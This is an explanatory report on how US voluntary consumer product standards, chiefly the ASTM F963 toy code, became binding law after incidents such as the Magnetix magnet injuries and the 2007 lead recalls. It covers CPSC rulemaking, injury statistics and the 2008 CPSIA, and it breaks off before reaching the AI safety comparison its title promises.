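# How Voluntary Consumer Product Standards Became Binding Law After Incidents, and What This Suggests for AI Safety Commitments

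## What a voluntary standard is and how it becomes law in the United States

A product safety standard is a written specification for how makers should build, test or label a product so that it does not injure people. In the United States, private organizations write most of these standards, which are called voluntary because no law requires makers to follow them. Some later become mandatory, which makes it illegal to sell a product that fails them. The American standards for toys and for products that contain button batteries both became mandatory after children had died. Developers of artificial intelligence have made voluntary safety commitments since 2023, and legislators turned parts of them into law in 2025 and 2026, so the older history of household products can now serve as a comparison.

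The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC, or the Commission) is the federal agency for most household products. Congress created it in the Consumer Product Safety Act of 1972 (CPSA). It covers about 10,000 types of product, from strollers to garage door openers, according to the Congressional Research Service's legal analysis *The Consumer Product Safety Act* (2018). For 2025 it had $151 million and 534 full-time posts, according to its *Performance Budget Request to Congress* (2025). An agency of that size could hardly write and update a standard for every product, and Congress has mostly told it not to.

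### Who writes the standards

ASTM International, once the American Society for Testing and Materials, publishes the toy standard, ASTM F963. UL Standards & Engagement (ULSE), which grew out of Underwriters Laboratories, publishes UL 4200A, the standard for products with button or coin batteries. Both work through committees of volunteers. ASTM International formed its committee on consumer products in 1973 at the Commission's request, and more than 1,000 people now take part. ULSE's *Get Involved in a Technical Committee* reports more than 500 committees and 4,300 members. Industry is prominent among the volunteers. The Toy Association, the toy makers' trade body, says in *US Safety Standards* that it leads the committee that reviews F963.

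Both organizations have rules to stop producers from outvoting everyone else. Under ASTM International's *Regulations Governing ASTM Technical Committees* (2023), each member counts as a producer, a user (a business that buys the product), a consumer, or "general interest", which includes government staff, academics and testing laboratories. Voting producers cannot outnumber the other voting members, and a subcommittee on goods for sale needs at least three of each. A company gets one official vote however many employees it sends. ULSE (2025) sorts its members into eight categories, lets none exceed half of a committee, and aims for a third. ULSE staff usually chair the committees but do not vote. ULSE does not require every category to have a member, so a committee can satisfy the balance rule without any consumers.

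A small task group drafts an ASTM standard. The subcommittee then votes on the draft over at least 30 days. At least 60 percent of its official voters must return a ballot, and two thirds of the votes for and against must be in favor. The main committee votes next under the same turnout rule, but 90 percent must be in favor. Anyone who votes no must give written reasons, and the subcommittee has to deal with each objection, even one from a member without an official vote. *Balloting and Handling Negative Votes* (2026), a set of ASTM International training slides, lists the possible outcomes. The objector may withdraw the objection, with or without a change to the draft's wording. The subcommittee may accept the objection, which takes the item off the ballot, or it may declare the objection unrelated or "not persuasive" by another two-thirds vote.

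The voting rules make a proposal easier to block than to pass. Just over a third of the votes can stop it in the subcommittee, and just over a tenth can stop it in the main committee, while producers may hold up to half. The balance rule therefore prevents producers from imposing a standard, but they can still block one. Consumer members could do the same if enough of them took part. Producers can also leave a panel. Product Safety Letter, a trade newsletter, reported that some manufacturers on an ASTM panel for adult magnet sets said they would drop out if a stricter proposal passed. The panel had only three manufacturers, so losing one would have put it in breach of the balance rule.

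Commission staff sit on many of these committees. According to CPSC's papers for a 2016 rule change, they bring analyses of deaths and injuries, run laboratory tests and sometimes supply draft wording. Until that change, they could not vote or hold leadership posts. Congress's auditors at GAO had pressed for staff to take a more active role, and GAO's *Consumer Product Safety Commission* records that the Commission began allowing both, subject to approval from its executive director's office. In fiscal year 2024, staff took part in 88 standards projects, 26 of which ended in a finished standard.

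### Why a voluntary standard carries weight before any law does

A maker who ignores a voluntary standard breaks no law, and the Commission cannot bring a case on that ground alone. But the Congressional Research Service notes that the Commission can consider this failure when deciding whether to seek a recall, and GAO also found that such makers can face consequences. Once the Commission has formally relied on a voluntary standard instead of writing a rule, section 15(b) of the CPSA requires manufacturers, distributors and retailers to report any product they learn does not meet that standard.

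Inspectors, insurers, retailers and lawyers also give manufacturers reasons to meet a voluntary standard. Fire marshals, electrical inspectors and building officials decide whether to accept equipment in their districts, and ULSE keeps its standards consistent with the national installation codes so that these officials can rely on them. For insurance purposes, an insurer's inspection department may be the approving authority, according to UL Standards' *Create an Account*. Large retailers commonly want a passing test report before they stock a product. In product-liability suits, lawyers use the standard as evidence of what a careful manufacturer would have done. Failure to meet it can count heavily against a defendant, though meeting it is not usually a complete defense. These pressures work best on firms with a reputation and assets to lose, and less well on anonymous online sellers, which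 have little of either.

### Three routes to binding force

Since Congress amended the CPSA in 1981, the law has favored voluntary standards. Under Section 7(b), as reprinted by the trade-law site CustomsMobile, the Commission "shall rely upon" a voluntary standard if compliance would eliminate or adequately reduce the risk and substantial compliance is likely. The Congressional Research Service counted only about 40 mandatory rules and bans under the CPSA between 1972 and 2018, most of them before 1981.

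Congress can get around this preference most directly by naming the standard in a statute. The Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 2008 (CPSIA) did this with F963, the toy standard. That same summer, Congress passed the Children's Gasoline Burn Prevention Act, which required closures on portable gasoline containers to meet the child-resistance requirements of ASTM F2517-05 within six months. The act treats this requirement as a rule issued by the Commission under section 9 of the CPSA, although the Commission had made none of the findings that section 9 requires. Congress can also ban a product without relying on a standard, as it did in 2022 with inclined infant sleepers and padded crib bumpers.

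Congress can instead order the Commission to make a rule under a simpler procedure. The CPSIA did so for durable infant and toddler products, such as cribs and bath seats. For these the Commission follows the ordinary process of the Administrative Procedure Act. It publishes a proposal, takes comments, and issues a final rule that answers them. Congress later ordered another rule in Reese's Law, the 2022 statute on button batteries. Congress has occasionally eased the court's review as well. For a standard on cellulose home insulation, the U.S. Code bars judges from demanding substantial evidence for "each particular finding" and has them look at the record as a whole.

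If Congress does nothing, the Commission can still act. Section 7 of the CPSA lets it set performance requirements and require warnings or instructions, and section 9 governs how it may use that power. The Commission made its rules on adult magnet sets this way.

### What the Commission must find when it acts alone

Section 9, which is section 2058 of title 15 in the U.S. Code, requires the Commission to consider four matters and publish findings on them:

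1. the degree and nature of the risk of injury;
2. the approximate number of products, or the types of product, that the rule will cover;
3. the public's need for those products, and the rule's probable effect on their usefulness, cost and availability;
4. any means of achieving the same aim with less harm to competition, manufacturing and trade.

It may not issue the rule at all unless it also finds:

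5. that the product poses an unreasonable risk of injury, and that the rule and its starting date are reasonably needed to remove or lessen that risk;
6. that the rule is in the public interest;
7. if the rule bans a product, that no feasible standard would adequately protect the public;
8. if makers have already adopted and implemented a voluntary standard for the same risk, either that compliance with it is unlikely to eliminate or adequately reduce the risk, or that substantial compliance with it is unlikely;
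9. that the expected benefits bear a reasonable relationship to the costs;
10. that the rule imposes the least burdensome requirement that prevents or adequately reduces the risk.

The eighth finding concerns when a mandatory rule can be issued despite an existing voluntary standard. It requires that the voluntary standard be too weak or that too few makers follow it. The Congressional Research Service's summary joins these conditions with "and", but the statute uses "or", so either one meets this finding.

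Industry still has several chances to prevent a rule. If the Commission begins with an advance notice, an optional step since 2008, it must invite anyone to submit an existing standard or a plan to write one. If a resulting voluntary standard looks adequate and manufacturers are likely to follow it, the Commission must end the proceeding. A 1990 amendment limited this requirement to standards that have final approval from the body that wrote them, so a promise to write one can no longer stop a rule. But when the Commission publishes a proposed rule, it must still explain why the efforts under way would not produce an adequate voluntary standard within a reasonable time.

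A proposed rule needs a preliminary analysis of costs, benefits and alternatives. The Commission must hear oral as well as written comments, and the final rule needs a second, fuller analysis. The statute allows 60 days from proposal to final rule, but the Commission may extend the period for good cause. According to the dates in CPSC's *Safety Standard for Magnets* (2022), this stage took 25 months for the first magnet rule and eight months for the second.

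The findings also give opponents grounds to challenge a rule. Anyone the rule adversely affects can challenge it in a federal court of appeals, which may uphold it only if substantial evidence on the whole record supports the Commission's findings. It may be enough to show that the injury estimate used to compare costs and benefits is unreliable, or that the Commission neglected the public's need for the product, without proving that the product is safe. A federal appeals court threw out the first magnet rule in November 2016, less than 20 months after it took effect. A standard that Congress has written into a statute is much harder to challenge because it doesn't depend on agency findings, which leaves opponents mainly with constitutional arguments.

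### Incorporation by reference

The federal toy regulation, part 1250 of title 16 of the federal regulations, cites F963 by name and edition instead of reproducing its text, and the citation gives the private document legal force. This method is called incorporation by reference, and the Director of the Federal Register, the government's official journal, must approve each use. Six editions of F963 have been binding in turn since February 2009, and CPSC lists the 2023 edition as the one for toys made after April 20, 2024. A regulation can also use a single part of a standard. For example, the 2022 magnet rule uses F963's method of measuring magnet strength.

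For toys and infant products, Congress went further and let a private committee draft changes to federal law. When ASTM revises one of these standards, it notifies the Commission, and the revision becomes law unless the Commission objects within a set time.

ASTM claims copyright in its standards and sells them, which has caused a long dispute. Critics argue that people must be able to read and copy the law without paying a private body. Standards organizations reply that sales fund their work, and that taxpayers or the industries concerned would otherwise have to pay for it. ASTM now offers free read-only copies of the standards incorporated into law online, which meets part of the complaint, but F963 refers to other ASTM standards that a toy maker may still have to buy.

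Two court cases tested the arrangement. In the first, a petitioner named Milice challenged the infant bath seat standard with the help of the New Civil Liberties Alliance (NCLA), a litigation group. NCLA's *Petitioners Appendix Vol. 2 Milice v. CPSC* (2020) includes three rounds of Commission rules on bath seats and a 2019 letter from ASTM's president to the Commission. The appeals court in Washington dismissed the petition in 2021 because it was filed too late, without deciding whether a law may be kept behind a paywall. In 2023, in a suit by ASTM and others against the nonprofit Public.Resource.Org, the same court held that posting incorporated standards online without charge or profit is fair use. The decision lets volunteers republish the standards but does not require the government to.

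### How the Commission counts injuries

Several of the section 9 findings depend on knowing how many people a product injures. The main source of these numbers is the National Electronic Injury Surveillance System (NEISS), a sample of hospitals with emergency departments. CPSC says it groups the country's hospitals by location and emergency department size, with a separate group for children's hospitals, and draws a sample from each group. Staff then record every emergency patient whose injury involved a consumer product.

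Each case carries a statistical weight, which is roughly the number of emergency visits nationwide that it stands for. Adding up the weights of all the cases that involve a given product yields the national estimate. Because a different draw of hospitals would have given a different total, the Commission also calculates a coefficient of variation (CV), the square root of the estimate's variance divided by the estimate itself. The 95 percent confidence interval is then

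estimate ± 1.96 × estimate × CV.

For an estimate of 100,000 injuries and a CV of 0.09, the interval runs from 82,360 to 117,640.

The Commission treats an estimate as publishable only if it rests on at least 20 sampled cases, comes to at least 1,200 injuries, and has a coefficient of variation (CV) of at most 0.33. Its website returns no figure when any of these tests fails. Even an estimate that passes can be imprecise. An estimate of 1,200 with a CV of 0.33 has a 95% confidence interval from about 424 to 1,976. Rare hazards still fail the tests because the sample covers only roughly 70 of more than 5,000 emergency departments (CPSC, 2026). As a crude average, each recorded case therefore represents about 70 actual ones. A product that sends 1,000 people a year to emergency departments would produce about 14 recorded cases, too few to publish unless analysts pool several years.

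The sample is changing, which complicates comparisons over time. CPSC drew a new one in 2021 after commissioning an outside review, and has been collecting data from the old and new hospitals side by side so that it can link the two series. A larger replacement, NEISS-R, is due in early 2027. It would collect data automatically from electronic health records at 100 hospitals across all 50 states, increasing the number of records from about 400,000 to 2 million a year, according to Foley & Lardner's *CPSC Announces Updated National Electronic Injury Surveillance System* (2026). Hospitals and privacy experts object that a contractor would handle identifiable records, and Democratic lawmakers have asked for a pause. Outreach slides told hospitals that they had to join, but the acting chairman, Peter Feldman, has since said that participation remains voluntary, as Route Fifty's *Trump administration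 softens demand for hospitals to share emergency room medical records* (2026) reported. If the hospitals that refuse differ from those that join, the estimates may be skewed.

The Commission also collects reports of individual incidents from consumers, companies with a duty to report, and death certificates that it buys from the states. A good report identifies the product and describes how the injury happened. Emergency-room notes often lack this detail, and the Commission follows up with the patient or family in fewer than 1 percent of NEISS cases. But nobody knows what share of all injuries the incident reports capture. A hundred reports may reflect a hundred injuries or ten thousand, and a rise after a news story may mean only that more people have learned where to report. The reports can therefore establish a minimum count and show how the injuries happen, but they can't provide a national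 rate. As a result, the Commission can have thorough documentation of a hazard that kills two or three children a year and still have no national estimate to weigh against the cost of a rule.

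## The toy industry's own code, 1969 to 2004

### The power to ban toys

Toys were among the few household products that federal law covered before the Commission existed. The Child Protection and Toy Safety Act of 1969 let the Secretary of Health, Education and Welfare ban toys with electrical, mechanical or thermal hazards. Time (1969) listed some then on sale: a blowgun whose darts a child could inhale, a soldering set that used molten lead, and a toy stove that heated to 600 degrees. Customers' complaints did much to get the act passed, according to DocsTeach, a site for history teachers. Arnold Elkind, a New York lawyer, also gave a House subcommittee seven pages of examples of dangerous but legal goods.

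Elkind chaired the National Commission on Product Safety, a temporary seven-member body that President Johnson had appointed in 1968. *Governing Safety*, a historian's account, reports that the commission held 22 days of hearings, many of them on what companies and nonprofit groups were doing about safety without federal intervention. The commission's final report of June 1970, reprinted in the Senate Committee on Commerce's *National Commission on Product Safety* (1970), linked household products to 20 million injuries and 30,000 deaths a year. Elkind told the senators that a comprehensive safety law might prevent about 15 percent of them. These numbers were rough, and he admitted that his staff had found no reliable source of injury data.

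The report called self-regulation "legally unenforceable and patently inadequate". Its main complaint was that if a standard needs the agreement of most manufacturers, the least responsible of them can hold it back. A firm that spent more on safety than the standard required could lose sales to one that spent less. Fear of antitrust law also discouraged competitors from agreeing to remove a hazard. Elkind said that the consumer members of standards committees were often "window dressing".

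The National Commission still left room for voluntary standards. It proposed a permanent agency that would identify a hazard, give industry and consumer groups a reasonable chance to draft a standard, and write a federal rule itself if they failed. It rejected government testing of all products before sale as too expensive.

Congress created the CPSC two years later. Kelman (1974), in *Regulation by the numbers*, noted that its authority reached nearly every consumer product that other laws did not cover. The agency also took over the Federal Hazardous Substances Act, which contained the power to ban toys. That power had worked slowly, and Elkind complained in 1970 that some toys that had prompted the 1969 act were still in the shops. In the CPSC's early years, court orders limited its checks on toys because its requirements did not define the hazards well enough and it had issued no test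 procedures, such as the test for sharpness an inspector would need to enforce a ban on sharp toys.

### From PS 72-76 to F963

By then, toy makers were writing a detailed specification of their own. The National Bureau of Standards, the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory, issued a draft, *Recommended voluntary product standard TS 215b, toy safety*, in August 1975. The department published the standard in 1976 as PS 72-76. According to a library record of the bureau's *Toy safety*, it ran to 27 pages, and the American National Standards Institute approved it the following March. The department's involvement may have eased the antitrust worry, but the content came from industry. ASTM's *Safer Toys for Children of All Ages* credits the toy industry with developing the standard, and Maxwell (2016), also writing for ASTM, reports that the trade association and its partners led the work.

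ASTM adopted the standard in 1986 and published it as F963. ASTM's balance rules limited producers' share of the votes, but the toy makers' association still had influence over the standard. Joan Lawrence, an executive of the association, has chaired the responsible subcommittee since 2001. ASTM's *Standard Consumer Safety Specification on Toy Safety* (1996), the 1996 edition, includes a footnote referring readers to the association's general counsel for interpretations, with a warning that ASTM does not review or approve them.

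The 1996 edition applied to toys for children through age 14, in normal use and after "reasonably foreseeable abuse" such as dropping a toy or pulling it apart. Its safety requirements came under 37 headings, including flammability and pompoms. It did not cover bicycles, playground equipment, kites, or risks that come with a toy's purpose, such as the point of a needle in a sewing kit or a fall from a riding toy.

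Many of the requirements were simple measurements. For example, on a toy strong enough to bear a child's weight, if a 3/16-inch rod fit into the gap along a hinge, a half-inch rod also had to fit at every position of the hinge. This meant the gap was either too small for a finger to enter or too wide to crush one.

### Which toy hazards were already law

Much of F963 restated federal rules. Tenenbaum (2016), who chaired the Commission from 2009, recalled that before that year only a "handful" of toy requirements were mandatory, including those on lead paint, small parts and electrical components. She wrote that the voluntary standard covered almost everything else. The text of the 1996 edition supports her account, though it lists somewhat more binding rules than she does.

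| Hazard | Federal rule cited in the 1996 edition | What F963 required beyond it |
|---|---|---|
| Lead in paint | At most 0.06 percent by weight | Limits on soluble lead and seven other elements |
| Small parts, toys for children under 3 | No toy or loose piece may fit inside a test cylinder | A blowing and sucking test for whistles and similar toys, at any age |
| Small parts, toys for ages 3 to 5 | Choking label | Nothing of substance |
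| Sharp points and edges, toys for children under 8 | Standard tests for both | Rules on splinters, bolt ends and projections |
| Toys that run on household current | Electrical safety requirements | Nothing of substance |
| Rattles and pacifiers | A separate rule for each | No intentional use of one plastic softener |
| Cords on toys for children under 18 months | None | Shorter than 12 inches, except on pull toys |
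| Plastic packaging film | None | Nominal thickness of at least 0.0015 inch |
| Hinges and folding parts | None | A lock or safe clearance for fingers |
| Sudden loud noise | Toy caps only | At most 138 decibels at 25 centimeters |

The hazards in the lower rows include strangulation and suffocation, so severity did not determine which hazards the law covered and which were left to the code. The order in which regulators and Congress had addressed them mattered more. For a hazard without a specific rule, the Commission could still pursue an individual toy, but it had to show that the toy was dangerous and could not rely only on a measurement such as the length of a cord.

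Congress did make that pursuit quicker with the Toy Safety Act of 1984. Under the older procedure, getting a dangerous toy off the shelves could take months. The Act gave the Commission the same recall power over toys that it had over other products, as CPSC's *President Reagan Signs Toy Safety Act* (1984) explained. This suited the agency, which Scanlon, then one of its commissioners, and Rogowsky described in *Back Door Rulemaking* as gradually moving away from general rules and toward decisions about individual companies.

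The Child Safety Protection Act of 1994 required the choking labels in the table, and the toy industry had asked for them. According to *Consumer Product Safety Commission*, an unsigned essay from about 1995, the Commission spent several years on a petition for labels on toys with small parts, then ended the proceeding without a rule. Meanwhile, states were becoming more active in product safety, and a voluntary standard cannot override state law. Manufacturers feared conflicting state requirements, so they asked Congress for the rule the Commission had declined to issue. The essay is a partisan source because it argues for returning most of the Commission's work to private bodies, but a writer with that view would have little reason to invent an industry request for federal regulation.

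The same essay reports that makers of disposable lighters abandoned a nearly finished voluntary standard for child resistance and pressed for a mandatory one. They too worried about state laws, and about cheap imports that would not meet a voluntary standard. In both cases, established firms came to prefer a binding rule when they faced the prospect of differing state laws or competitors that followed no standard.

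### The 1981 amendments

The labels required an act of Congress partly because Congress had made it harder for the Commission to write rules. By 1981 the agency had few supporters. According to *Setting Safety Standards* (Cheit, 1990), it had issued only about a dozen product standards, courts had struck down several, and it had looked foolish over matchbook covers and swimming pool slides. The new Reagan administration wanted to abolish it. *Reagan Wants to Ax Product Safety Agency* (1981), a press report from that May, quoted the budget director, David Stockman, as saying it had "adventured too far into some areas of regulation". His office had already recommended cutting the agency's budget by 30 percent.

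Congress kept the agency but rewrote its powers that August, making three main changes. Congress had set up the Commission in 1972 as an alternative to industry self-regulation, but now required it to rely on voluntary standards where they were adequate. The same duty went into the Federal Hazardous Substances Act, so it applied to toy rules under either statute. The amendments also removed the Commission's authority to prescribe a product's composition, design or packaging, according to notes in the U.S. Code, which left it with performance requirements, warnings and instructions. Finally, they added the findings on costs and on the least burdensome requirement to section 9.

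Many in industry backed the change. According to the 1995 essay, they expected more say over a voluntary standard than over a federal rule, and fewer inspections and penalties. Voluntary standards were also quicker to write and easier to amend. Some of the agency's staff had worked with the standards bodies for years because they knew they could not match those bodies' engineers. Consumer groups objected, and in 1990 they won some concessions. Congress strengthened the duty to report products that fail a standard on which the Commission has relied and, in *Public Law 101-608* (1990), ordered the Commission to set up procedures to monitor compliance with such standards.

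The Commission, which had to do this monitoring, was much smaller by then. *Health and Safety Regulation* (Viscusi, DeMuth and Burnley, 1994) lists 871 full-time posts there in 1980, 502 in 1985 and 487 in 1989. That was a 44 percent fall over nine years, compared with about 11 percent across all the health, safety and environmental agencies listed. The Commission's budget fell from $43 million to $36 million and then $34 million in the same three years. Consumer prices rose by about half between 1980 and 1989, so its real spending power nearly halved.

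GAO counted employees instead of posts and found a similar fall, from 814 in April 1981 to 502 in August 1987. Regional offices lost more than half their staff. The number of investigators fell by 36 percent, and the number of scientists and engineers fell by 31 percent. These losses made the new legal test harder to meet, because the Commission needed engineers to show that a voluntary standard was too weak and investigators to show that too few makers followed it.

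### Did the code work, or did it keep regulation away?

One argument for the code is that, at little public expense, it addressed dozens of hazards that the Commission had not reached and, at its pace of rulemaking, was unlikely to reach soon. In places it also exceeded the legal requirements for other products. Lawrence points out in ASTM's account that the toy standard required locked battery compartments at a time when television remote controls had no such requirement.

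Injury totals are not enough to judge how well the voluntary code worked. The Women's Congressional Policy Institute's summary of a House hearing gives 11 toy-related deaths and about 206,500 injuries for 2003. Eleven deaths is a small number for an industry with $20.7 billion in sales, but the total does not separate hazards under binding rules from hazards under the code alone. Many of the injuries may also have been falls from riding toys, which the code did not try to prevent. Finally, the figures lack a comparison with a similar country or period in which the whole standard was binding.

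At that hearing, Representative Jan Schakowsky took the opposite view, complaining that the few existing standards were "set by the very industries looking to make profits", which were then expected to police themselves. She also overstated the effect of the 1981 amendments when she said that the law prohibited the Commission from setting mandatory standards.

Cheit's book, the most careful study of the general question, compares public and private standards for the same hazard in four fields: grain elevators, aircraft fires, woodstoves and gas space heaters. None of his cases concerned toys. He found that public standards were usually stricter and sometimes excessive, while private ones varied more than critics supposed and were occasionally very demanding. Private bodies tended to start early and keep revising their standards, but government tended to act late, often after a disaster, and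 to write one rule that it never updated.

He was skeptical of the idea that industries write standards mainly to forestall regulation. The theory is hard to refute, because a lax standard and a strict one can both be read as attempts to keep the government away. It also fails to explain the many private standards that no agency threatened to replace. He found the motive dominant in only one of his cases, gas space heaters. There the committee tightened its standard in several ways while the Commission was considering a rule. But it would not require a sensor that shuts the heater off when oxygen runs low until the Commission had done so, even though the device was inexpensive and one company already sold it.

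If toys followed this pattern, the threat of a rule would have improved the code until makers balked, and further improvement would have required an actual rule. The dates fit, though they prove little: the industry drafted PS 72-76 in 1975, when the Commission was new, had 884 staff positions and was free to impose its own standard. Federal law also shaped the content of F963. Cheit found that private committees usually resist designing for misuse, yet the toy standard required it and cites federal abuse tests. Federal regulation, which the code is supposed to have replaced, therefore accounted for some of the code's strength.

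The makers' motives matter less for the years after 1981, because from then on the statute let an adequate and widely followed code block a federal rule. Critics could reasonably say that the code forestalled regulation, but Congress had intended that. Viscusi and colleagues, who wanted regulators to weigh costs more carefully, judged that the Commission's record had disappointed both its supporters and its opponents, and they faulted the administration for cutting regulation when it should have improved it.

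Congress was behind most of the new binding rules for toys in these years. Lawn darts, for example, had drawn complaints before the 1969 act and were banned in 1988 on Congress's orders. According to the 1995 essay, the ban went ahead over the objections of commissioners who could not make the findings that the law required.

The case for the code is weakest on compliance. The 1981 test depends on compliance, yet in 2012 Congress was still asking GAO to find out how far manufacturers followed voluntary standards. Imports made the question more pressing for toys than for most products. A member of the National Commission told the Senate in 1970 that a large share of the toys the commission considered unreasonably hazardous came from abroad, and an American trade association has limited influence over a foreign factory. Even full compliance would not have helped with hazards the committee had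 yet to consider, such as magnets, which none of the 37 headings in the 1996 edition covered.

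## Magnetic toys, lead paint and the law of 2008

In the early 2000s, small magnets made of neodymium, iron and boron, far stronger than ordinary refrigerator magnets, became cheap enough to put in toys. If a child swallows two of them, or one and another piece of metal, they can attract each other through the walls of the intestine, cut off its blood supply and tear holes in it. The first symptoms look like a stomach virus. A Chicago Tribune investigation, reprinted in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Chicago Tribune, by Staff* (2008), found that the Commission's investigators had documented one such injury in 2000, in an eight-year-old who swallowed magnets from a fast-food toy. They documented another in 2003, in a girl whose surgeon told the agency to expect more.

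### Magnetix and its two recalls

Rose Art Industries launched Magnetix, a line of building sets with magnets inside plastic pieces, in 2003 and labeled it for ages three and up. Neither federal law nor the industry's code dealt with the toy's main danger. The federal ban on small parts applied only to toys for children under three, and F963 had no section on magnets. Rose Art still had a general duty to report a dangerous defect to the Commission within 24 hours of learning about it.

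Customers soon complained that magnets were falling out. In May 2005 Sharon Grigsby, who ran a preschool in Indiana, called the Commission's hotline after one of her five-year-old pupils needed emergency surgery. The agency sent her a form letter saying it had the resources to follow up only a few complaints. Six months later, on Thanksgiving Day, 20-month-old Kenny Sweet died near Seattle with about nine magnets in his intestines. His parents had kept him away from his brother's set because he could choke on the plastic pieces, but they did not know that magnets were falling out of it.

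Rose Art reported the death in December 2005 and blamed unusually rough play by the older children. It later told the Commission that it kept no records of complaints. According to CPSC's *Mega Brands America To Pay $1.1 Million Civil Penalty For Reporting Violations* (2009), a subpoena showed that the company had received more than 1,100 complaints about loose magnets by the time it reported the death. Mega Brands, a Canadian company, had bought Rose Art in July 2005 and said that the previous owners never told it about the problem. The Tribune cited court records indicating that Rose Art executives had disclosed the complaints before the sale. Mega Brands' American subsidiary paid $1.1 million to settle the allegations of late reporting. Before 2008, the Commission could seek at most $1.825 million for a related series of violations.

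Jonathan Midgett, a Commission scientist, recommended a recall around Christmas 2005, but it did not come until March 31, 2006. The Commission could force a recall only through a long legal process, so it negotiated with the company. In most cases, federal law also required it to notify a manufacturer before criticizing a named product, and the manufacturer could go to court to stop the announcement. A senior recall officer said at a trade show that she spent half her day negotiating press releases. Four more children went to the hospital with Magnetix injuries in March 2006, while the two sides settled the terms.

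The recall covered about 3.8 million sets. The Commission knew of 34 incidents by then, including the death and four serious injuries, according to CPSC's *Child's Death Prompts Replacement Program of Magnetic Building Sets* (2006). But the recall left out every set still in the shops. Mega Brands said these were an improved version, and the Commission accepted this without testing them. The old and new boxes looked the same, so parents and shop staff could not tell them apart. The Government of Canada stated in its notice about the same program, "This is not a recall." In the first four months of the recall, the company received 12,000 requests for replacements, equal to about 0.3 percent of the recalled sets.

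On April 19, 2007, after months of questions from the Tribune, the Commission expanded the recall to another four million sets. By then it knew of Kenny Sweet's death and 27 intestinal injuries, at least 15 of which came after he died. CPSC's *Magnetix Magnetic Building Set Recall Expanded* (2007) reports that at least ten of the injured children were between 6 and 11. Mega Brands had responded to the death by raising the recommended age to six, which could not have protected those children. Reporters could still buy recalled sets at nearly every store they visited that spring, and several large retailers stopped selling Magnetix only when the Tribune asked them about it.

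### The industry's code gets a magnet section

The committee responsible for F963 set up a task group on magnets in June 2006 and approved new requirements on March 15, 2007. ASTM International's *Magnet Ingestion Injuries Addressed in ASTM Toy Safety Standard* presents the nine months of work as evidence of urgency. That was quick for a committee of 150 people that had to reach consensus, but the approval came almost 16 months after the death and more than three years after the surgeon's warning.

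A Tribune reporter listened to the committee's conference calls. Toy makers argued that a toy that shed strong magnets should be acceptable if its box carried a warning, and they proposed tests that Magnetix sets would have passed. Midgett and two consumer advocates objected. In the end the committee required tests that imitated play, and a toy would fail if it released a hazardous magnet. The committee did not say how many times a tester had to attach and detach the pieces. It also required no warning on toys whose magnetic parts were too big to swallow, although the magnets inside them could still come loose.

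The American Academy of Pediatrics wanted to ban any toy with magnetic pieces small enough to swallow. It first voted against the draft standard, then withdrew its vote when the committee promised to revisit the subject within a year. Toys had no magnet requirements at the time, and the pediatricians explained that they did not want to delay even a weak standard while children were being hurt.

In June 2008 a Commission engineer reminded the committee that it had agreed to review the wording of the magnet warning and had not done so. In the same letter, CPSC's *Subcommittee Concurrent Letter Ballot F15 (08-06)* (2008), he questioned the limit on magnet strength, a flux index of 50, because the committee had derived it from a convenience sample of toys on the market. He thought the limit would catch most dangerous magnets, but he could not rule out injuries from weaker ones, especially if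 several stacked together in the bowel.

### Lead paint was already illegal

The magnet recalls might have remained a specialist concern without the lead recalls of that summer. In August 2007 Mattel recalled 1.5 million Fisher-Price preschool toys worldwide, including Sesame Street and Nickelodeon characters, because their paint contained lead. TMCnet (2007) called it the most damaging recall of the year up to then. Other recalls followed, and senators began to speak of a "summer of recalls". The Senate Democratic Caucus put the total for the year at more than 20 million toys.

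Federal law already limited lead in the paint on toys to 0.06 percent, and the voluntary standard, F963, merely repeated that limit. Making F963 binding would not have changed the legal status of the lead-painted toys, although people often tell this story as the failure of a voluntary standard that then had to become law. Senator Susan Collins, whose staff investigated toy safety that year, blamed careless or unscrupulous factories and suppliers that used cheaper lead paint. In the debate printed in the Congressional Record for July 31, 2008, she said that customs officers had no authority to seize and destroy dangerous imports, so an importer turned away at one port could try another. The Commission also gave customs little information about which shipments to check.

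The usual account fits magnets better. Mattel also recalled toys that summer because small magnets could come out of them, and Kidscreen's *TIA leads Chinese safety standards push* put the number sold worldwide at 18.2 million, about 12 times the size of the Fisher-Price recall. Kidscreen attributed the loose magnets to a manufacturing error, but Mattel executive Thomas Debrowski told Chinese officials that September that the company's own design was at fault. A design requirement might have caught that flaw when better inspection of Chinese factories would not have, but F963 had no such requirement for magnets until March 2007. Congress therefore faced both a poorly enforced law and a hazard that the code had missed.

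### A depleted Commission before Congress

The Commission had about 400 employees in 2007, fewer than half as many as in 1980, and a budget of $62 million. Democrats often said that it had only one full-time toy tester, working in a cramped and outdated laboratory. That described the laboratory accurately enough, but Midgett and the engineers who worked with the F963 committee also dealt with toys.

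It also lacked enough commissioners. The chairman, Hal Stratton, resigned in the summer of 2006, leaving two members. The Congressional Research Service's *Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 2008* explains that two members could act as a quorum for only six months after a vacancy. After that the Commission could not order a recall or make rules, so it could not have written its own toy standard, whatever the evidence. Congress restored the two-member quorum for six months from August 3, 2007, and it lapsed again in February 2008.

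Senator Dick Durbin and Representative Bobby Rush held the first hearing in Chicago on June 18, 2007, before Mattel's lead recalls. They were responding to the Tribune's articles on Magnetix, and both promised legislation (Callahan and Falk, 2007, *Consumer watchdog could get more teeth*). At a Senate hearing on September 12, Mattel's chief executive, Robert Eckert, apologized for the lead recalls. *Senate panel grills toy industry over safety issues* (Chain Store Age, 2007) reported that the witnesses agreed on the need for better testing for hazardous materials, faster recalls and an overhaul of the Commission. In November, a House subcommittee heard testimony on the bill that became the CPSIA. The witnesses included Hasbro, pediatricians, consumer groups and the Commission's two remaining commissioners (Occupational Health & Safety, 2007, *ANSI Outlines 'Toolbox' of Toy Safety Initiatives*).

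Senator Tom Coburn disputed that there was a crisis. He argued that the recalled products had caused few reported injuries, that lead poisoning was at historic lows in many areas, and that recalls showed companies were finding problems. He had a point about the publicity, which did not closely match the harm. But lead damages a child's nervous system gradually, so a lack of emergency visits is weak evidence that leaded toys were harmless. His argument works less well for magnets, because CPSC (2007) had counted at least 33 children who needed emergency surgery after swallowing magnets from toys.

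### Why Congress made the whole code law

The CPSIA lowered the lead limits, required testing, and gave the Commission more staff and bigger penalties. Congress could have answered the lead recalls with these measures alone, without addressing F963. Senator Bill Nelson of Florida added the toy standard through an amendment in the Senate Commerce Committee. He traced his interest to two visits in the summer of 2007, neither involving lead. In Tampa he met emergency doctors who had treated children with magnets in their intestines, and in Jacksonville he met a family who had lost two children when a toy disco ball overheated and caught fire.

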